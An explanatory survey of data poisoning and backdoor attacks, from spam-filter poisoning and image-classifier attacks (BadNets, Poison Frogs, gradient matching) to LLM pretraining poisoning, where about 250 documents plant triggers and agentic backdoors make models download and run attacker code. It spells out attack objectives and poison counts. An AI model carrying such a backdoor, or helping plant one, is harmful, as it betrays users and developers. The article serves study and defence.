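# Training data poisoning: robust training as a defence, and why adversarial examples answer a different threat

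## What is data poisoning, and how does it differ from fooling a finished model?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the resulting model misbehaves as the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters an input to a finished model, such as an image or an email, so that the model gets that input wrong. Practitioners have confused the two for at least twenty years. The confusion matters in practice because a defence that protects a model against altered inputs may do little against a corrupted training set.

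### How a model learns, and when an attacker can act

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and found that the great majority concern supervised classification, in which a model learns from examples that already carry the right answer. For a spam filter, each example is an email x with a label y, either "spam" or "ham" (the trade's word for legitimate mail). The model is a function f(x; θ) whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer for one email lies from the label. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all n examples:

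θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Every example counts equally in the sum, whoever supplied it, which makes poisoning possible. If an attacker adds a set P of examples to the clean data D, training minimises the sum over both sets and generally ends at different parameters. The people training the filter then get a bad one even though they followed the procedure correctly.

After training, the parameters θ̂ stay fixed and the model runs on new, unlabelled inputs. An attacker at this stage cannot change θ̂ but can still choose what to feed the model. Evasion means finding an adversarial example, an altered input x′ that is close to a genuine input x but for which f(x′; θ̂) gives the wrong answer. The size of the change is usually capped at ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. For images, ε is often a small amount per pixel; for an email, it might be a number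 of added words.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. They place poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. They list model poisoning separately, as an attack in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly and need not touch the data.

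### One kind of spam filter, two attacks

Researchers in the 2000s measured both attacks on statistical spam filters. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled, and then tried to get spam past the finished filters. Each filter amounts to a list of word weights and a threshold. In one of them, a naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word is

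log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | ham) ],

which is positive for words commoner in spam and negative for words commoner in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message when the weights add up to more than the threshold. A spammer who appends enough words with negative weights therefore drags the total down until the message gets through. Using words guessed from public text collections, 150 additions or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 30. No weight in either filter changed at any point, so this is evasion.

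The crudest way to poison a spam filter is to mislabel its training mail. A spammer can join a labelling scheme like Hotmail's and mark his own advertisements as legitimate. This pushes the filter towards treating advertisements as legitimate, so he can later send them without rewording them. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that their own data might contain some malicious labels.

Poisoning does not require false labels, though. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular free filter, with emails that went into the training set under their correct label, spam. What did the damage was the text, long lists of ordinary words. SpamBayes starts from a raw score for each word w,

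P(w) = s(w) / ( s(w) + h(w) ),

where s(w) is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain w, and h(w) is the corresponding share of ham emails. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 emails of each kind, and a piece of jargon from the user's trade occurs in 10 ham emails and no spam. Its score is 0. Now 101 attack emails containing the word join the training set as spam. The share s(w) rises to about 2%, h(w) is still 0.2%, and the score jumps to about 0.91. A word that used to vouch for a message now counts heavily against it.

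SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when attack emails made up 1% of its training set and each contained 90,000 words common in Usenet newsgroups. Nelson and colleagues note that the 1% figure understates how much text the attack added. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

Both papers describe a "dictionary attack", but the attacks are different. Lowd and Meek added random dictionary words to a spam message sent to a finished filter. This backfired because so much spam already contained random words that the additions made the message look more like spam. Nelson and colleagues added dictionary words to the filter's training mail, which was very effective.

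The trade press used "Bayesian poisoning" both for slipping spam past a filter and for corrupting the filter's database of words, as Graham-Cumming (2006) found in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*. He sorted attacks by outcome, separating those that get spam delivered from those that make the filter block good mail. But poisoning and evasion can have the same outcome, as his own experiment shows. He took a filter that retrained itself on every message it classified and sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which diluted the spam probability of every genuine spam word. After 341,700 of these messages, the filter's detection rate had dropped from 99.80% to under 97%, and 101 real spam messages got through. He judged the attack impractical. It still counts as poisoning because it corrupted what the filter learned, even though it got spam delivered, as evasion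 does. Attacks should therefore be classified by what the attacker altered and when.

### What poisoning can achieve

Availability poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues call "indiscriminate", lowers a model's overall accuracy. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, the poisoned filter misclassifies so much legitimate mail that users may well switch it off, which lets all the spam through. Because the damage is broad, routine accuracy tests usually detect it.

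Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter at test time. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam full of words likely to occur in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. With 300 such emails against an inbox of 5,000, and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the 20 target emails in the test. The rival's message arrives exactly as the rival wrote it. (Readers who go to the paper will find older vocabulary. It uses "causative" for attacks on training and "exploratory" for evasion, and counts any attack that blocks good mail as an availability attack, this one included.)

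A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a patch of pixels. A spammer might get messages containing an odd phrase into the training set labelled as legitimate, then put the phrase into every advertisement. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning to 2017, when researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned that class to images bearing the patch. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. A good backdoor has a high attack success rate but leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged, which makes it hard to notice in ordinary testing.

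Any of these attacks may also be clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human would call correct. Checking labels by hand therefore gives no protection. The attack on SpamBayes qualifies, since its emails were spam. Clean-label poisoning suits an attacker who can supply examples but cannot control how others label them. This is often the case in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service and antivirus software then assigns the label.

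### What the attacker has to control

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model may have. Three concern data: control of training data, control of test inputs, and a "label limit", which is actually a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the poisoned examples. The other three are control of the model's parameters, control of the training code, and the ability to query the model. They treat the attacker's knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence.

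Evasion requires control of test inputs, while availability and targeted poisoning require control of training data. A backdoor attack requires both, because the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later present it in a test input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature needs both. An attacker who controls the training code, for instance when a company outsources its training, can install a backdoor without poisoning the data, but the trigger still has to appear in the input later.

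This double requirement is why people mistake backdoors for evasion. Anyone who watches only the deployed model sees an altered input and a wrong answer in either case. Even examining the input may not show which attack it is. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on signs, which is evasion, but a sticker could also trigger a backdoor. "Universal" perturbations, single patterns that cause errors on most images, behave much like triggers even though nobody has touched the training data.

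An adversarial example exploits a flaw left by ordinary training on clean data. A backdoor trigger works because poisoned examples taught the model to respond to it, and a model trained on clean data would not be expected to do so. Retraining from scratch on clean data should therefore remove the backdoor, but the new model would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

| Threat | What the attacker alters | When | Are training labels wrong? | How the failure shows |
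|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Before training ends | Sometimes | Accuracy falls on ordinary inputs |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Before training ends | Often not | Wrong answers on a few chosen, unaltered inputs |
| Backdoor | Training data, then the input | Before and after | Often, but clean-label versions exist | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |
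| Evasion | The input | After training ends | No | Wrong answer on the altered input |

The names of the defences are also easy to confuse. Robust training changes the learning algorithm to limit the effect of corrupted training examples on the model. Data sanitisation finds and removes suspect examples before or during training. A certificate, in this setting, is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of training examples are corrupt. Two other methods also change how the model trains, but their purpose is to resist evasion. Adversarial example augmentation adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training set. Adversarial training is the stronger form, which computes new adversarial examples at every step.

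### The first attacks

The first known poisoning attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues, dates from 2006 and involved computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. A system named Polygraph collected suspicious network traffic and extracted signatures, the strings of bytes common to a worm's copies, so that firewalls could block anything containing them. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes a worm that sends a decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy shares some random filler with its copy but lacks the bytes that the break-in depends on. Polygraph would tend to pair each copy with its decoy and build a signature from the filler, which is useless against the next copy. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate 80% noise in its data, but deliberate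 noise could defeat it at 50%.

Research on data poisoning may have begun before 2006, depending on what one counts. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. In one test, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Theoretical work by Kearns and Li dates from 1988. Nelson and colleagues describe it as bounding the error that an adversary can cause by controlling a fraction of the training set, so Vassilev and colleagues appear to be mistaken in citing it as an early instance of evasion.

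Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users had taught it to produce offensive statements. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Both systems were open to poisoning after their release because they kept learning from what users sent. Each time a model retrains on new data, attackers get another chance to corrupt that data.

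## How do poisoned examples change what a model learns?

An attacker choosing effective poisons has to predict how training on them will change the model's parameters, which is much harder than finding an input that fools a model whose parameters are already fixed.

### A problem inside a problem

In evasion, with θ̂ fixed, the attacker looks for the x′ that

maximises ℓ( f(x′; θ̂), y ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

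In poisoning the parameters depend on what the attacker does. Let θ̂(P) be the parameters that training produces from the clean data D together with the poisons P. Let A(θ) be the attacker's own loss, which is low when a model with parameters θ behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker then has to

choose P to minimise A( θ̂(P) ), where θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) over D ∪ P.

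This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's optimisation contains the learner's. Cinà and colleagues use this form for all three kinds of poisoning and change only A. For availability poisoning, A is the negative of the model's loss on clean held-out examples. For targeted poisoning, A is the loss on the target with the attacker's label, plus the loss on clean examples, so that the model stays accurate enough to pass its tests. For a backdoor, inputs carrying the trigger replace the target.

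The extra difficulty shows up when the attacker tries to improve a poison p by small steps. In evasion, one backward pass through the network gives the effect of every pixel of x′ on the loss. A pixel of p affects A only by moving the trained parameters, so the chain rule gives

dA/dp = (∂A/∂θ) · (dθ̂/dp),

and the last factor is the change in the outcome of a whole training run when p changes slightly. For simple models with a single best θ̂, calculus supplies it. The gradient of the training loss L is zero at θ̂, and differentiating that condition yields dθ̂/dp = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂p, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ. Cinà and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with the first attack of this sort, in 2012, against support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest margin they can find.

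A deep network has far too many parameters for this to be practical, and it has no single minimum. The direct alternative is to differentiate through every step of training, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, call intractable. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiated through only a couple of training steps at a time, still needed about as much computation as 8,900 passes through the training data, by their count. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a proof that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no efficient method is known for solving every case. Work on careful solvers continues at small scale. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, includes a test on regression poisoning with 100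 training points.

This should not reassure the defender much, because an attacker needs only a good enough set of poisons, not the best one. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats most known attacks as heuristics for the two-level problem, and several of them avoid the inner optimisation.

### Flipping labels

The simplest way to poison training data is to change some of the labels and leave the inputs alone. Take a two-class model with score w·x, labels y = ±1 and the common logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). A training step on one example moves the weights w in the direction y·x, by an amount proportional to 1 / (1 + e^(y w·x)). Flipping y reverses the direction and changes the size of the step. If an example has true label +1 and a score of 3, the model already gets it right, so this factor is only 0.05 under the true label but 0.95 under the false one. A flipped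 label on an easy example can therefore move the weights about twenty times as far as the correct label would.

Some label flips do much more damage than others. Cinà and colleagues report that random flips can fall far short of the worst case, and that finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is NP-hard. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) offers heuristics for choosing which labels to flip. One treats labels as continuous numbers and follows the gradient that raises the model's test error. Another searches for groups of flips whose effects reinforce each other. Both assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the system and its training data, so they measure how much damage is possible rather than how much an outsider could do. Most of this early work attacked linear models with two classes. *BadLabel* (2023) extends label flipping to deep networks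 with many classes.

Lowering a deep network's overall accuracy through poisoning is difficult because the attacker wants high loss on clean data, while training reduces loss on data from the same source. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether such attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings. A backdoor avoids most of the conflict with training because it causes wrong answers only on inputs that ordinary data do not contain.

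### Stamping a trigger

*BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack in 2017. The attacker stamps a patch onto copies of randomly chosen images, gives the copies a label of the attacker's choice, and adds them to the training set alongside the originals. The attacker doesn't need to do any optimisation beyond ordinary training.

One experiment on handwritten digits used a single bright pixel as the trigger, placed in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. A separate network was trained for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and each network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of the images with the added pixel.

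The attack works because the bright pixel is the only consistent difference between the ordinary 1s labelled "1" and the stamped 1s labelled "5" in the training set. A network can fit both groups by classifying digits by shape as usual and overriding the result when the pixel is lit. Gu and colleagues compare this to two networks side by side, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that merges their outputs. The user has fixed the network's design, so the attacker cannot add a second network, and the weights of the existing one must perform both tasks.

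In their traffic-sign experiments, they used a yellow square as the trigger. The poisoned network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also trained a version to give random wrong answers to signs with the trigger, and found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

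They then retrained the network on clean Swedish signs, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stamped ones. Multiplying the weights into the three groups of neurons by 20 before retraining cut accuracy on stamped signs to 45.1%, though clean accuracy also fell, to 68.3%. This is better evidence than the firing pattern alone, because changing those neurons changed the strength of the backdoor.

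The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues had to adjust training settings to make the error converge. Their results show what mislabelled, stamped examples can teach a network, but an attacker who can only contribute data has less control. Anyone who inspects the training set could also notice the false labels.

### Making two images look alike to the network

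Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, described an attack that uses neither a false label nor a trigger. It exploits how a network represents an image before classifying it. The layers before the final one turn the image x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and the final layer separates the classes with a boundary in the space of those features.

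Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a fish, the target t, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes a photograph b of a dog and computes a poison

p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term brings the poison's features close to those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between them. Starting from the dog image b, the computation alternates between a gradient step that reduces the distance in features and a step that pulls the pixels back towards b. A person would correctly label the result "dog". A network trained on clean data would classify it as a fish, so the poison is itself an adversarial example, placed in the training data with its correct label.

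Many developers take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its final layer for their own task. φ then stays fixed, so the poison remains next to the target fish in feature space. Retraining rotates the boundary to put the poison on the dog side, which usually puts the target there too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that told dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, with one poison image for each, and it succeeded every time. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

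They warn that a 100% success rate is not typical. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, including the poison, so it could fit every example exactly, whatever its label.

A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a smaller network. The early layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were and the boundary barely moved. In effect, training repaired the flaw in φ that the poison relied on. To prevent this, they made 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. The network could not easily separate the target from all of the poisons, and retraining moved the target's features into the wrong class. The attack worked about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons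 were dogs.

The attack also depends on knowing φ. Features that coincide in one network may be far apart in another, so *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) crafts its poisons against several networks at once.

### Imitating the gradient of a mislabelled example

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would work when the victim trains from scratch, starting from random parameters, and φ does not yet exist. They began with the most obvious targeted attack, which is to put the target image xᵗ into the training set under the attacker's label y′. A network that fits its training data will then label the target y′. An attacker who cannot insert a mislabelled image can still try to reproduce its effect on training.

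That effect is a gradient. At each step, training moves the parameters against the gradient of the training loss, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size. The attacker's loss is A(θ) = ℓ( f(xᵗ; θ), y′ ), and for a small step it changes by about

−α · ∇A(θ) · ∇L(θ).

If the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss point in broadly the same direction, a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The victim so trains the network towards the attacker's goal without seeing the target.

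To bring this about, the attacker takes a network trained on clean data, freezes its parameters, and selects some training images that genuinely belong to class y′. The attacker then adjusts their pixels to minimise

1 − cos( ∇A(θ), sum of the poisons' gradients ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The match is in direction only, because the size of gradients varies too much over the course of training. After each of 250 adjustment steps, the attacker clips the changes so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The whole procedure runs eight times from random starting points, and the attacker keeps the best result.

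The attacker aligns the gradients at one setting of θ, but the victim's training passes through thousands of others, so the alignment may not last. Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls if the alignment persists and the steps are small enough, but they do not prove that it persists. Instead, they measured the average alignment in an 18-layer network and found that it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but was negative on clean data.

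On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack poisoned 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 (ε = 16). It succeeded in 90% of trials against an 18-layer network, compared with 1.25% for the Poison Frogs objective run in the same framework and 42.5% for MetaPoison. Success depended heavily on small details of the victim's training. Many developers randomly shift and flip their training images, and in a related test this cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to about 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while crafting the poisons.

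The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Changing 0.05% of them, with ε = 8, fooled a newly trained network in 80% of trials, and computing the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

The poisons worked less often when the attacker guessed the victim's architecture wrongly. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark with ε = 8, poisons made with the 18-layer network worked 45% of the time against the same design but only 8% of the time against an older one, VGG11. Crafting them on a mixture of designs raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%. In a test on Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose models the attacker could not inspect, training on a poisoned copy of ImageNet made the attacker's label the top prediction in one run out of five.

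### Room for a second rule

A model can learn from poisons without getting worse at its ordinary task only if it has the capacity to fit both the poisons and the clean data. A linear classifier with two inputs shows how. Suppose the clean data are (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −. The second coordinate is always zero in clean data, so an attacker can use it as a trigger. The attacker takes the negative point, sets its second coordinate to 1, and adds the result, (−1, 1), to the training data as a poison labelled +.

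Like an SVM, the learner picks the shortest weight vector (w₁, w₂) for which the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least 1 on every point labelled + and at most −1 on every point labelled −. The clean points both require w₁ ≥ 1. The poison requires −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 2 because w₁ is at least 1. The shortest weight vector that meets all these constraints is (1, 2), whereas without the poison it would have been (1, 0).

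The new classifier gets every clean point right, because w₂ has no effect when the second coordinate is zero. But the trigger changes a negative point (−a, 0) to (−a, 1), which scores 2 − a, and this is positive whenever a is less than 2. Points with a larger a need a stronger trigger. For example, changing (−3, 0) to (−3, 2) gives a score of +1.

Adding a million more copies of each clean point does not change the solution, because the copies repeat requirements that (1, 2) already meets. The poison then makes up less than one in a million training examples but has the same effect.

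*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turned this idea into a general theory. It defines the memorisation capacity of a learning problem, which measures how much the learner can memorise on top of the task. For a given true rule and a given set of rules the learner can express, the capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs to which the learner can assign any combination of k labels, one per set, and still agree with the true rule on ordinary data with probability 1. For linear classifiers with d inputs whose clean data vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 1 in the example above.

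A successful backdoor, by the paper's definition, exists if the capacity is at least 1 when the sets consist of triggered inputs, but cannot exist if the capacity is zero. A capacity of k lets an attacker plant k different triggers at once. With enough unused dimensions, a trigger pointing in a random direction will probably work, so the attacker need not know what the clean data look like.

Their theorem also gives a sufficient number of poisons, which grows in proportion to

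( VC + log(1/δ) ) / ε_adv,

where VC is a standard measure of how rich the learner's set of rules is (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension), δ is the chance that the attack fails altogether, and ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will tolerate failure. The number of clean examples does not appear. A defender who collects more clean data makes the poisons a smaller share of the training set but does not necessarily weaken them.

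This conclusion depends on the learner fitting every example. Manoj and Blum show that a linear learner with a suitable cap on the length of its weights cannot fit enough poisoned examples if the trigger's length is at most the clean data's margin. In the example above, only the weights (1, 0) fit the clean points under a cap of 1, so the poison stays misclassified and its loss remains a warning sign.

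A softer limit can make the share of poisons matter again. Suppose the learner minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average amount by which points miss their required scores. With k copies of the poison among n training points, nearly all of them clean, and λ small, w₁ stays at 1 and w₂ equals k/(nλ), capped at 2. The trigger flips (−1, 0) only if w₂ is greater than 1. With λ fixed, adding enough clean data brings w₂ down to 1 and the backdoor stops working. The attacker then has to add poisons in proportion to restore it.

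Deep networks often have enough spare capacity to fit arbitrary labels, so they seem closer to a learner that fits everything. But Manoj and Blum acknowledge that VC dimension does not explain how neural networks generalise. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more in a large language model.

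## How much poison is enough, and can an attacker place it?

Early experiments on poisoning language models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. The common "Chinchilla-optimal" rule sets the amount of text at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and an attacker who must control 0.1% of them has to supply 260 million.

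In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a simple backdoor in a model of that size with 250 documents. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, and 0.1% of the training data would be about 620 times as many.

### The 250-document experiment

The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

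The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so gibberish scores high. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

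The attack failed in models of every size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it had raised perplexity by more than 200 in all of them at the end of training. The table shows how far this is from the old assumption, using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
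|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

When the backdoor appears during training is further evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters. In Anthropic's graphs for the two largest models, perplexity starts to climb once a model has trained on somewhere over 100 poisoned documents, whether the training set contains 250 of them or 500. The smallest model needed more, and with 250 documents it ended with a weaker backdoor than the others, so the number required is better described as "near-constant" than "constant".

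In the main runs, larger models were trained on more clean text. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poisons. The extra runs on the smaller models help separate these effects because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisons, as one would expect if the model had enough spare capacity to fit them alongside everything else.

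Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisons the model had seen. Each poison was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes in a single training step. They guess that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

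In another test, they took copies of Pythia saved early, midway and near the end of pretraining and trained them on batches made up entirely of poisons. About four batches were enough for the attack to work each time, however much clean text the model had already seen. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisons. This is many more than 250, though packing the poisons together probably wasted some.

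The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisons required. When they planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes they tried. A formula fitted to those runs is

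attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisons. Solving it for β at a success rate of 80% shows that a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, raises the number of poisons needed by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on other training settings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was cut to a sixteenth of its highest value.

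### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They first post-train it to be an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on good answers and then training it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their gibberish models, and their evidence on later clean training comes from their other backdoors.

In Pythia, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned samples were mixed in, but three cases were too few to show a pattern. Right after poisoning, the model also sometimes reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further clean training largely stopped this, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident. In Llama, a long run of clean fine-tuning after the poisoning brought the attack's success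 rate close to zero.

They also simulated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. After 2,000 such examples, the backdoor in Pythia had almost vanished, and about 100 brought its success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which real post-training would do only if the developers happened to train against whatever the attacker had chosen.

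Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tried more realistic post-training. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1% of the data, and then applied both stages of post-training with clean examples. Three of their four attacks survived:

- A gibberish backdoor, which worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.
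- A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, including any private instructions in it.
- A bias towards one product or one false fact over another, with no trigger at all.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the backdoor, since the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. Complying with harmful requests is also the only one of the four behaviours that ordinary safety training specifically opposes, which would fit the result with German questions.

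In the earlier experiment, the gibberish backdoor survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. That was 1 million tokens, only about 2.4 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But every model in the earlier experiment trained on the same amount of text, so it could not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data mattered.

Poison without a trigger affects anyone who asks about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and the model's harmful output rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles of misinformation cost about $5 to generate. Poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those scores would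 not have noticed. The effect is much weaker than in the gibberish experiments, but it does not require a trigger in the prompt.

### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no one has shown that 250 documents can install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and experiments in 2026 suggest that they do.

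Two of these experiments concern agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or running commands. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. An attempt counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, though the threshold is well above the 50 to 90 examples that switched GPT-3.5-turbo into German. The attacker also needed at least as many harmless examples as poisoned ones to keep the behaviour hidden.

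Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) went further by taking poisoned models through a complete training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then applied clean post-training that included reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model did this on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that might occur in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

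These percentages overstate how often a single attempt would succeed, since a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The result still shows that a harmful pretraining backdoor can outlast realistic post-training. It also shows that how the poisoned documents are written matters, as well as how many there are. With the same number of documents, the best way of writing them achieved 92.7% and another achieved only 3.2%.

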